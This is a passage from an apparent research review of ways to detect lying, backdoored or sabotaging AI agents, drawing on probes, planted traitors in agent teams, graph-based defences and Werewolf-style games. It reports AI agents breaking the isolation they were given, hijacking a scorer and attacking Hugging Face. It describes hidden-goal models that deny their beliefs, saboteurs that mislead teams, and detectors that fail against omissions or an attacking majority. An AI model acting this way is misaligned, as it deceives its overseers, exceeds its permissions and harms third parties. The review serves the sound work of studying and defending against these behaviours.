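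Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar weakness in detectors that aren't probes. They trained whole language models to answer the question "Did you lie?" The lies came from 12 settings in which models had a reason to lie, such as playing chess badly to avoid a shutdown or protecting a client's reputation. An answer was a candidate lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates and changed about a quarter of the labels, which shows how hard it is to tell a lie from confusion.

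Hopkins and colleagues trained their detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types it covered. On new types, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Combining more datasets didn't help. Detectors transferred between similar lies. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped them detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

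If lies in Werewolf are just one more type of lie, a detector trained on them could do very well in Werewolf and poorly elsewhere. Larger models may need less training. When Hopkins and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-235B whether a response was a lie, it had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But some of the lies were easy to catch because the model's instructions explicitly told it to lie.

### Lies that come from training

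In a social deduction game, the prompt gives the traitor its role, but an agent that acquired a hidden goal in training has no such prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested whether detectors built on prompted lies also work on lies learned in training.

Cooney and colleagues needed models that knew they were lying. A model that has learned to say the sky is green isn't lying if it believes this or is only repeating a phrase. The researchers examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied. So they trained 13 of their own and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the models' private reasoning. One of these models reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but if she asks, it says it has no information about her gender.

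The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
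| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked most trained lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because its alarm threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary answers would raise an alarm. To find a better threshold for a new setting, an operator would need examples already identified as lies.

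Training was not the only cause of the decline. The first probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did badly when a prompt told the model to keep the user's gender secret, so they seem to be poor at detecting this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The probe on "did you lie?" did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline probably comes from the training.

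A judge model that read the liars' private reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly an artefact, because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. They also rechecked a well-known result by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. After Cooney and colleagues corrected how the code set the threshold, the probe caught 73%.

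Across 31 models, all the detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies from more capable models. It is unknown whether this holds for trained lies, because all 13 of Cooney and colleagues' lying models come from two closely related models.

### More varied training data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement the model should know is false. Most of the sources adapt existing datasets by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Some are deception games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software.

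The researchers tested these probes on agents doing computer tasks. Some agents were told to carry out a secret side task as well, so this is close to a planted-traitor test, except that each agent works alone. After every step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

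The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a Kimi K3 monitor did. But that rate applies to each step, so an honest agent that takes 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because less specific questions produced false alarms in long episodes. An operator who doesn't know what form the sabotage will take may not know what to ask.

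These results are encouraging for probes, but they don't show that games make good training data. The games belong to a group of sources that supplies only 18% of the transcripts, and the rest could explain the probes' success. Training the same probes without the games, and then on the games alone, would show how much the games contribute.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight, a little over 0.80 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that pretends to be bad at mathematics. This is a clear improvement, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies recognisable from the model's private reasoning, and a badly placed threshold doesn't lower an AUROC. They also found that a simpler method,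 which compares how likely the model is to admit a lie with how likely it is to deny one, worked about as well as the probes on these models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked, the AUROC fell to 0.75. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 2% of the denials, which is no better than chance. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. Questioning a backdoored agent before its trigger appears might fail for the same reason.

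### Can role-play teach a detector about lying?

Playing a werewolf is a kind of role-play, so a detector built from role-play is similar to one built from games. Al Zami and colleagues had models play honest and deceptive characters, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction in activation space, and a response scores higher the further its activations lie toward the deceptive end. The method needs no labeled examples of real lies.

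On Llama 3.3 70B, the role-play detector had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also beat the ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored only 0.453. The Qwen score stayed poor after Al Zami and colleagues got the model to stay in character much more often.

They also checked whether the detector was responding to wording. Of Llama's answers about hazardous knowledge, 190 were exactly "I do not know the answer," and 78 of those were lies because the model did know. The role-play detector had an AUROC of 0.721 on these answers, no better than the best randomly chosen directions. A detector based on the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer scored 0.793. It failed a similar test on Gemma, although that test included only 34 lies.

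Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. At those rates, a detector that judged each agent once at the earlier company, where ten of 10,000 agents are compromised, would catch about five compromised agents and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones.

### Deceiving without lying

Even a perfect lie detector would miss an agent that does harm without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect only statements the model believes are false, excluding misleading truths. Hopkins and colleagues also warn that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

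Suppose the hijacked documentation agent from the first section knows that a component has a security hole and tells the others, "This component supports our database and has good documentation." Both claims are true, so a lie detector has no lie to flag, even though the agent does harm by leaving out the security hole.

Asking a direct question can turn an omission into a lie. If someone asks whether the component has any known security problems and an agent that is hiding one says no, a detector has a false statement to catch. This is partly why Hollinsworth and colleagues add questions after each step. The method depends on someone asking about the right thing and on the agent knowing about the problem.

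Many compromised agents wouldn't know they were compromised. An infected agent may sincerely call an unsafe component safe, and an agent with a wrong goal may see no reason to hide it. A lie detector should clear both, because neither is lying, but the operator still needs to find them.

Training can also push an agent towards omission. After training, He and colleagues' model told fewer falsehoods but concealed more. An attacker can also ask for an omission. In the email scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the agent's summary left out an urgent message, but every sentence in it could have been true.

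## How are compromised members found in working teams of AI agents?

An agent that harms its team without lying may still be detectable through its effect on the other agents. In several tests, researchers planted saboteurs in a team and checked whether a detector could identify them from the team's messages.

*Who's the Mole?* is the closest of these experiments to a social deduction game. Each team has one saboteur, instructed by a prompt. The teams answer knowledge questions, solve mathematics problems, and write code and biographies.

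### Sabotage that looks like help

The saboteurs use four methods. They argue for an answer that is defensible but worse than the best one. They gradually steer the discussion towards a different problem from the one the user asked about. They present false information as common knowledge, for example by recommending a software library that doesn't exist. They also overload the team with unnecessary checks and analysis.

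When every agent could talk to every other, honest teams solved 84% of the coding tasks. This fell to 55% with a saboteur that spread false information and to 51% with one that changed the problem. A saboteur that caused delays hardly affected accuracy on one set of knowledge questions (83%, against 85% for honest teams), but its teams used 68% more tokens, which cost the user money.

Adding honest members didn't help. With a saboteur that changed the problem, teams of three solved 56% of the coding tasks and teams of six solved 31%. The saboteur may simply have had more agents to mislead. However, the researchers give no success rates for honest teams of the same sizes, so larger teams might be worse at these tasks even without a saboteur.

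### Personality scores and interrogation

The paper's detector, AgentXposed, works in three stages. First, a language model reads each agent's role and early messages and scores it out of ten on six personality traits. These come from HEXACO, a model used in psychology, and include honesty and conscientiousness. In the second stage, the language model scores the agent again after each turn and measures how far each trait has moved:

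change = |score now − first score|

If the average change is more than one point, the third stage begins. The detector questions the agent using ideas from the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. It points out contradictions, plays down the seriousness of deception to encourage an admission, and bases each question on the previous answer. The answers change the personality scores again, and the detector flags agents whose scores have moved far enough.

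The researchers tested detection only on knowledge questions, not on coding or mathematics. Depending on the type of sabotage and how the team communicated, AgentXposed caught 56% to 78% of saboteurs, and 75% to 84% of the agents it flagged were saboteurs. Delay was the hardest type of sabotage to detect. Saboteurs using two cruder, undisguised attacks were much easier to detect, and AgentXposed caught up to 95% of them.

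The paper doesn't report how many honest agents the detector accused, but its percentages are consistent with a test of 80 saboteurs in each condition, in which the detector caught 45 to 62 of them and wrongly flagged 12 to 16 honest agents. If each team had three members, as the role descriptions suggest, the false-positive rate would be 7.5% to 10%. In the earlier example of a company with ten compromised agents among 10,000, about 99% of such a detector's accusations would be false.

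Some of those accusations would probably fall on honest agents that disagree with the rest. In an example from the paper, the correct answer to a history question is the Battle of Badr, and one agent argues for the Battle of Uhud. The detector lowers that agent's scores for honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness, partly because the agent departed from the accepted view. This agent was a saboteur, but an honest agent with a mistaken belief might have argued in much the same way. The interrogator is also instructed to explore "patterns of disagreement with consensus", although a team whose majority is wrong needs someone to disagree.

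It isn't clear how much the personality model contributes. AgentXposed worked better with HEXACO than with the Big Five, another set of personality traits, in every condition. But the HEXACO prompt also includes instructions to look for overcomplicated arguments and attempts to steer the team towards worse solutions, which are two of the four kinds of sabotage. The Big Five prompt has no such instructions. HEXACO's advantage may therefore come from advance knowledge of what the saboteurs will do, which an operator facing a new kind of sabotage wouldn't have.

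The researchers also tested ways to respond when the detector flagged an agent, but only with the saboteur that argues for worse answers. Removing the flagged agent raised accuracy by around ten percentage points in several conditions but lowered it on coding tasks, perhaps because the team lost a worker. When the researchers instead reminded the agent of its proper role, accuracy on coding tasks rose by two to four points.

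Zhou and colleagues later tested AgentXposed on teams in which attackers argue for wrong answers, with less favourable results. Removing flagged agents cut the share of agents giving wrong answers from 59% to 49% on common-sense questions but raised it from 18% to 36% on mathematics problems. The increase may have occurred because the detector removed honest agents who had the right answer.

### Scoring agents on a message graph

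Other detectors also use the pattern of communication. Such a detector represents the seven-agent software team from the first section as a graph, with a node for each agent and an edge wherever one agent sends messages to another. A text encoder turns each agent's message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. A graph neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages, and the detector gives every agent a suspicion score. The system cuts the links to and from the agents it flags, and the others continue without them.

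G-Safeguard, an early detector of this kind, was trained on conversations in which the attackers were labeled. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, object that an operator may have no labeled examples of the next attack. Their detector, XG-Guard, is trained only on teams without attackers.

XG-Guard represents a conversation's theme as the average of the numbers for all its agents, then scores each agent by its distance from that average. Suppose, for simplicity, that each honest agent's message is represented by 0 and each attacker's by 1. With three attackers among eight agents, the average is 0.375. Honest agents are 0.375 away from it and attackers are 0.625 away, so the attackers look more suspicious. With five attackers, the average is 0.625 and the honest agents look more suspicious. The method therefore assumes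 that most agents are honest, as Pan and colleagues state.

During training, XG-Guard compares each agent with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of another chosen at random, and learns to score the first comparison low and the second high. This should help it notice an agent that goes off topic, for example by suddenly asking for someone's personal details, but a saboteur that stays on topic may be harder to find. The results partly fit this. XG-Guard's AUROC was about 0.99 when attackers misused tools, for example to steal private information, and 0.87 to 0.91 when they pushed wrong answers to common-sense questions. Pan and colleagues did not test the disguised sabotage from *Who's the Mole?*.

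The detector also scores individual words, because a malicious instruction may take up only a small part of a long message. It combines the two kinds of evidence like this:

agent's score = message score + c × word score

Here c is the covariance between the two sets of scores, which is positive if agents with suspicious messages also tend to use suspicious words. If the two sets disagree, c is negative and the word scores count in reverse. When Pan and colleagues used a simple average instead of this rule, the AUROC for tool attacks fell from about 0.99 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

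The word scores also help an operator see why the detector flagged an agent, though they sometimes highlight punctuation marks. In one example they highlight "should be accepted as accurate". An attacker that uses such phrases is making little effort to hide, and AgentXposed did much better against undisguised attacks, so XG-Guard's results may overstate how well it would do against a careful saboteur.

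### Three suspects in every team

A detector that gives each agent a suspicion score also needs a rule for how many agents to flag. In their tests, Pan and colleagues always treat the three highest-scoring agents as attackers.

Pan and colleagues don't give the number of attackers in each team, but a later paper with a similar set-up describes a team of eight agents, three of them attackers. If their teams had the same mix, their system had the number of traitors in advance, as a Werewolf player does. In an honest team of eight, the same rule would isolate three honest agents every time, a false-positive rate of 37.5%.

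This problem does not show up in the AUROC. XG-Guard's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.996 across all tests, and G-Safeguard's was between 0.95 and 1.00. Labeled examples helped most with the common-sense questions, where G-Safeguard's AUROC was at least 0.98.

### Attackers and the agents they mislead

INFA-Guard, a defence from Zhou and colleagues, gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being infected. It tracks how an agent's messages change between rounds, because an infected agent starts out honest.

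It then checks these scores against the graph, where an infected agent should have a neighbour that is either an attacker or infected. When a suspected infected agent has no suspicious neighbours, the detector clears it if it is more than two steps from any known attacker and isn't rapidly becoming more suspicious. If the agent fails either condition, the detector also flags its most suspicious neighbour. A Werewolf player reasons similarly when she notices a villager has changed his mind and asks who persuaded him.

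Zhou and colleagues prove that every infected agent has such a neighbour, but the proof assumes that honest agents never go wrong by themselves. An honest agent that reasons its way from a right answer to a wrong one would look infected, and the detector might then accuse a neighbour that didn't cause the error. The honest players' errors in QUACK suggest that this could happen often.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the replies of infected agents. When attackers misused tools, this cut the share of agents behaving wrongly from 67.5% to 2.1%.

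That result measures repair as well as detection. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o, a stronger model, did the rewriting, and its instructions include giving the correct answer. Some of the improvement may come from asking a better model. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the repairs hurt performance more than removing any one part of the detector. But INFA-Guard also worked well when the agents ran on Qwen3-235B, over which GPT-4o probably had little advantage. In that test, it cut the share of wrong answers to common-sense questions from 79% to 13%. Having GPT-4o rewrite the replies of randomly chosen agents would show how much the detector adds.

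The method also worked in larger teams without further training. After three rounds, it had reduced the share of agents behaving wrongly from 20.9% to 9.1% in teams of 20, and from 17.3% to 9.2% in teams of 50.

### Tracing an attack to its source

An agent seen spreading a false claim may have got it from elsewhere. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace such a claim to its source.

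The graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, so eight agents working for three rounds produce 24 nodes. Edges connect each node to the same agent's node in the next round and to the nodes of agents that use its messages. A simple scorer picks the three most suspicious nodes, using only what the agents said. A small language model called the inspector then explores the nodes around each of these. It can read an agent's incoming messages, memory and tool results. At each step, it either adds a neighbouring node to the suspicious group or stops.

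The researchers trained the inspector on simulated attacks in which they knew which nodes the attack had contaminated. Its reward was higher the more closely its group matched the contaminated nodes, with a small penalty for each added node to discourage it from selecting every node.

After the inspector stops, another model judges whether each node in the group is harmful. The sources are the harmful nodes that don't follow from any other harmful node. PropGuard repairs these, for example by cleaning a corrupted memory, then reruns everything that depended on them.

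In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, three of eight agents have instructions to argue for a wrong answer to a question about logical fallacies. The five honest agents start with the right answer, but the whole team ends up agreeing on the wrong one. The scorer's three starting points are all attackers from the opening round, and the repaired conversation produces the right answer.

In a harder example, the attackers have false memories, and the scorer gives higher scores to the honest agents they have misled, so all three starting points are innocent. A group that voted out its three most suspicious members at this point would remove three victims and keep every attacker. The inspector follows the messages back and finds all the attackers, but it also wrongly includes one honest agent. That mistake does little harm, because PropGuard only makes the honest agent write its reply again.

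Yan and colleagues also varied the number of starting points from one to five. PropGuard did well with one, and the benefit of adding more levelled off, so PropGuard doesn't need to start with as many suspects as there are attackers.

### The same detectors in different papers

The XG-Guard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard papers each compare their detector with G-Safeguard. All three include tests on randomly connected teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds.

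| Attack and source | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions, Pan and colleagues | 38% | 19% | 25% | – | – |
| Common-sense questions, Zhou and colleagues | 59% | 32% | – | 23% | – |
| Common-sense questions, Yan and colleagues | 45% | 27% | – | 29% | 18% |
| Misuse of tools, Pan and colleagues | 32% | 6% | 7% | – | – |
| Misuse of tools, Zhou and colleagues | 68% | 13% | – | 2% | – |
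| Misuse of tools, Yan and colleagues | 48% | 25% | – | 18% | 7% |
| False memories, Pan and colleagues | 27% | 4% | 6% | – | – |
| False memories, Zhou and colleagues | 38% | 18% | – | 6% | – |
| False memories, Yan and colleagues | 46% | 18% | – | 12% | 8% |

All four detectors clearly help, but how much depends heavily on who runs the test. With G-Safeguard, 6% to 25% of agents responded wrongly when attackers misused tools. With INFA-Guard, the figure was 2% in Zhou and colleagues' own tests and 18% in Yan and colleagues'. On common-sense questions, INFA-Guard did better than G-Safeguard in the first set of tests and slightly worse in the second.

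Yan and colleagues say that they built their teams the same way as Zhou and colleagues, so the difference is surprising. A different repair model could be one reason. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o for every defence, while Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for PropGuard's repairs and may have used it for INFA-Guard's too. These detectors' results vary even when the benchmark questions and the model running the agents are the same, so predictions about how well they would work in a company should be cautious.

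### Which assumptions of the games remain?

The detectors differ in how much they know before they see a team.

| Detector | What it learned from | How many agents it flags | Results on kinds of attack absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentXposed | No training, but a prompt describing some of the sabotage | Any number | None reported |
| G-Safeguard | Labeled attacks | Three, in Pan and colleagues' comparison | None reported in the three comparisons |
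| XG-Guard | Teams without attackers | Always three | AUROC of 0.87 to 0.996 |
| INFA-Guard | Labeled attackers and infected agents | Any number | None reported |
| PropGuard | Labeled attacks and how they spread | Any number, starting from three suspicious nodes | None reported |

XG-Guard has the best evidence on unfamiliar attacks because its training includes no attacks. However, Pan and colleagues used different training settings for different datasets, and if they chose those settings by looking at the results, the attacks were not entirely new to the system. PropGuard's inspector trained only on randomly connected teams and then worked on teams connected as chains, trees and stars, but this tests new arrangements of agents, not new attacks.

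None of the papers on AgentXposed, XG-Guard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard reports a test on teams without an attacker. AgentXposed's prompt includes a warning that there may be no malicious behaviour, whereas a Werewolf player knows there is a traitor. But all the conversations used to test AgentXposed contained a saboteur. The false-positive rate could be lower in an honest team than in one with an attacker, because nobody is misleading the honest agents, or higher, because the most unusual agent is now innocent.

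The tests also share other features with the games. The researchers choose the attackers before the work begins, and nobody joins or leaves except when a defence removes or replaces someone. Most conversations in the graph experiments last three rounds, about as long as a short game of Werewolf. The attackers follow fixed instructions and don't learn what the detector looks for. Most of the tasks have a known right answer, so an agent that argues for a different one stands out more than it would in a discussion of product design.

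However, unlike social deduction games, these experiments don't require members to find the traitors themselves. The ordinary agents have a task to finish and get no reward for accusing anyone, while a separate detector reads the messages. Every agent in a team also runs on the same model, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing that one agent writes like a different model. The honest players trained by He and colleagues might have succeeded that way.

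### When the attackers were the majority

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was very different from these tests. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep its agents isolated from each other. According to the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, which METR published in August, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

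These agents were given an ordinary task, not a traitor's role, and became attackers apparently in part to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scorer worked.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also outnumbered the rest, whereas a game of Werewolf would have ended before that point. The other 500 were not clearly honest either, since they had used the same forbidden board. The base rate is therefore 58% if the operator is looking for agents that attacked Hugging Face, but 100% if the operator is looking for agents that broke the isolation rule.

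A majority like this would defeat a detector that looks for outliers. In the simplified version of XG-Guard, with attackers at 1 and everyone else at 0, the average would be 0.58. That is closer to the attackers, so the detector would flag the agents that stayed out of the attack. INFA-Guard's check on neighbours wouldn't help much, because on a shared message board every agent is a neighbour of an attacker.

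The operator might still learn how the attack began by tracing its source. But PropGuard fixes the damage by correcting the source and rerunning the steps that followed, which works for an answer to a multiple-choice question but can't undo a break-in at another company.

Simply checking for messages between agents might have been more useful than traitor inference. If agents are supposed to be isolated, any such message breaks a rule, and a monitor can report it without working out who is hostile. The monitor would need access to the channel the agents were using, which is difficult if the operator doesn't know the channel exists.

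The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. In the planted-traitor experiments, by contrast, a detector is already reading the right conversation and looking for an attacker.

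One incident can't show how often compromised agents form a majority, or how they usually become involved. These agents all belonged to one company and were taking the same kind of test, which may have made it unusually easy for them to act together. Large attacks are also more likely to be discovered. If a single agent had quietly recommended unsafe software to its team, there might have been no victim to report it and no investigation.

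## Which changes to the games would make their results more informative?

Researchers could test how much each of the games' assumptions matters by running the same detectors on the original game and on a version that relaxes that assumption. If the results barely differ, the assumption was harmless.

### Games that may have no traitor

Curvo's software lets researchers choose the number of traitors, but the honest players always know that number. The results would be more informative if the number were drawn at random, for example with no traitors in 80% of games and one to three in the rest. The players would know that the number varies, but not how many traitors are in their game.

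Games without traitors would need new rules. Under Curvo's rules, the honest side wins as soon as no traitors remain, so such a game would end immediately. It would have to run for a fixed number of rounds, and the honest side could score a point for each honest member still in the game at the end. The nightly killings would also have to be removed, because they prove that there is a traitor. The harm should instead be something that could also happen by accident, such as a failed mission.

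Researchers should run games with no traitors to measure how often a detector accuses someone when nobody is guilty. If it flags 5% of honest players in games with two traitors but 30% in games with none, its results in ordinary games are a poor guide to a company where most teams have no compromised agents. If the rate stays at 5%, the detector doesn't depend on there being a traitor to find. Researchers should also run games that have two traitors but don't reveal the number, to separate the effect of knowing the number from the effect of the number itself.

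### Honest players who make mistakes

*SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a puzzle in which some players are unreliable without meaning to be. In each round, every player says whether another player is the criminal. Investigators always tell the truth. Rumormongers believe they are investigators, but their statements are true or false at random. Lunatics wrongly believe they are the criminal. A language model reads three rounds from one player's point of view, then names the criminal and its own true role.

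Models did worse as the researchers added unreliable players. In the six-player version with both Rumormongers and Lunatics, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the criminal 88% of the time, GPT-4o 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 41%. Models that don't reason at length almost never realised that they were a Rumormonger or a Lunatic. An infected agent is in a similar position to a Rumormonger.

The puzzle is more controlled than a real game: fixed rules generate the statements, there is always one criminal, and the researchers checked that every puzzle has a single solution. In live play, researchers could vary how many honest mistakes players make by giving some an exact record of where they have been and others a faulty one. If a detector flags more honest players as their mistakes increase, it is at least partly detecting error rather than treachery.

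### Accusations that cost something

In Curvo's game, every survivor has to vote for someone. Players could instead be allowed to accuse nobody, and the honest side could lose points for each honest member it removes. *POIROT* (2026) already allows abstention in a different setting, where agents vote on which parts of a multi-agent system caused a failure and may name several or none.

As the penalty for a wrong accusation rises, a good player should accuse less often and be right more often when it does. If a player accuses just as often whatever the penalty, it is probably accusing out of habit, and its votes in the ordinary game are weak evidence of how sure it is.

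Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried something similar with transcripts of finished Werewolf games. They asked models for the probability that a given player was the werewolf, and whether they would vote that player out under various stated penalties, bets and probability thresholds. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of these answers well, even when the decision was posed in a way not used to fit the formula. This suggests that strong models can adjust how readily they accuse. However, one of the Werewolf prompts treats a missed werewolf as 2 to 19 times as bad as a false accusation, so voting is worthwhile at probabilities as low as 5% to 33%. Making the false accusation the worse mistake would test whether models can also require stronger evidence before accusing.

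A false accusation can also do harm that the games don't measure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which someone wrongly blames a working agent for a fault, and the agent can't access the evidence that would clear it. The agent should leave its work alone and ask for that evidence. The tests record whether it accepts the blame and changes something that was correct, then replay later events to see what breaks.

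### A player who wants to be accused

In Triadic Werewolf, Mittal made accusation risky by adding a Jester, who wins only by being voted out. If that happens, both the village and the werewolves lose. The other nine players are six villagers, a Doctor and two werewolves. Mittal left out the Seer, whose reports would give the village reliable evidence. Players debate, vote and give their reasons, hear the suspects' defence, and vote again. They remove someone only if a majority of the survivors vote for them.

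GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each played 20 games, with the same model in every role. Overall, the Jester won 55% of the games, the village 37% and the werewolves 8%. Mittal also ran 11 games among GPT-4.1 agents with an ordinary villager in the Jester's place. The village won all 11, compared with 35% of matching games with a Jester. This suggests that voting out whoever looks most suspicious is enough to win the ordinary game, so a high win rate in that game is weak evidence of careful inference.

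The players' instructions included a warning that a suspicious-looking player might be the Jester, but in 13 of GPT-4.1's 20 games the werewolves lost by helping to vote out the Jester on the first day. DeepSeek-V3.1 then read transcripts with the roles hidden and identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than picking one of the four roles at random. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts separates a Jester from a werewolf, but another reader might find a difference that DeepSeek missed.

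The Jester probably exaggerates the problem, since honest agents in a company don't try to get themselves removed. A more realistic role would be a loyal player with unusual habits, whose removal reduces the village's score but doesn't end the game. If villages remove this player nearly as often as they remove the Jester, they would probably also remove honest agents that work in unusual ways.

### New names, hidden labels and traitors who learn

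Ellawela's Avalon players remembered earlier games, but they kept their names and drew new roles each time. A game could test open membership by letting a removed traitor return under a new name, still a traitor, alongside honest newcomers. Researchers would measure the total harm each traitor does and compare detectors that use a player's whole history with those that use only the latest messages. If the history-based detectors lose their advantage once players can change names, that advantage depended on fixed membership.

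Role labels are easier to deal with. Researchers can delete the system prompt that gave Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probe its perfect scores, along with any private reasoning that restates the role, and give the two sides arbitrary names that change from game to game. The resulting fall in AUROC shows how much the detector relied on labels. As a related precaution, Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their Werewolf training examples so that a player's side doesn't predict whether a statement is false, which prevents a lie detector from succeeding just by recognising werewolves. The same balancing wouldn't suit a traitor detector, which should infer a player's side from the player's conduct.

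Traitors could also train against the current detector. Mittal's experiment shows that notes from earlier games can be enough for a traitor to adapt. In half of the games, the model wrote notes on what had worked for the Jester, and the Jester in the next game read them. DeepSeek's Jester won three games out of ten without notes and seven out of ten with them. GPT-4.1's Jester won seven without notes and six with them, but in a larger run that reassigned the roles among the names before every game, notes raised its win rate from 63% to 93%.

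Werewolves could keep similar notes that include the detector's score for each of them. After each round of games, researchers would measure how much harm the traitors do and what share of them the detector still catches at a fixed false-positive rate. If the detector catches fewer traitors and they do as much harm as before, its original performance depended on traitors who didn't adapt. If traitors avoid detection only by giving up sabotage, the detector still protects the team.

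### Recording beliefs as well as wins

A village can win by luck or lose despite good reasoning, so it helps to record whom players suspect. In Gao and colleagues' July 2026 study, the module that tracks beliefs converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and adds an amount for each event:

change = weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source

Suppose a player starts with a 37.5% suspicion of someone, who is then accused. If the accusation has a weight and direction of one, suspicion rises to 57% when the accuser's credibility is 0.8, but to only 42% when it is 0.2. Gao and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the results aren't exact probabilities, but anyone can trace each change to its cause. The module can also run without the players seeing it, so researchers can compare its record with what the players did.

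Across 1,080 games, this record includes details that can't be seen in the win rate. In the main comparison, the Witch, who can poison one player, used the poison in 29 of 200 games when players couldn't see the module's beliefs, and 22 of the victims were on the Witch's own side. When players could see them, the Witch poisoned 11 players, four of them on its own side. The Witch poisoned seven werewolves in each case, so the improvement came entirely from poisoning fewer allies. These counts are small, and the cause is uncertain for the reasons given in the first section.

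The module was only moderately good at finding werewolves. Its top suspect was a werewolf 69% of the time, but that figure includes the beliefs of werewolves, who know their partners. When only the village had the module, the figure was 49%, compared with about 37.5% for guessing.

The module's beliefs may differ from the players' own. Smolin and Wilder's method gets closer to the players' beliefs because it infers them from the model's own answers. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures an observing model's beliefs before and after an accusation in Werewolf. Larger models were better at telling the roles apart, but models of all sizes tended to accept accusations, becoming more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. The effect was stronger when the model already trusted the accuser, even if the accuser was on the werewolves' side. A compromised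 agent with a good reputation could exploit this tendency, which win rates alone would not reveal.

### Checking words against actions

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, moved Among Us into Minecraft's three-dimensional world, where six crewmates and two impostors see images of their surroundings as they walk around. The researchers identified 23 kinds of deception by impostors. Some are verbal, such as inventing an alibi, and others are physical, such as pretending to do a task or killing only when nobody is watching. Another is a mismatch between what an impostor says in a meeting and how it votes.

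In 192 games, a language model acting as judge found 2,194 faked tasks and 692 invented alibis. A detector that reads only the meetings would miss the faked tasks. An operator could check an AI team similarly, for example by comparing an agent's claim that it ran the tests with its command log.

The crewmates won 105 of these games, but only seven by voting out the impostors. They won the other 98 by finishing their tasks, so their win rate barely measures traitor inference.

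The labels can't yet show how suspicious a behaviour is, because they cover only impostors. Honest crewmates also wander and run from danger. Researchers would need to count how often crewmates do things that look the same from outside, without using the impostors' private notes on what they intend. Ahn and colleagues also warn that some of what they label as deception may be competent play.

### Do the best detectors in games stay the best?

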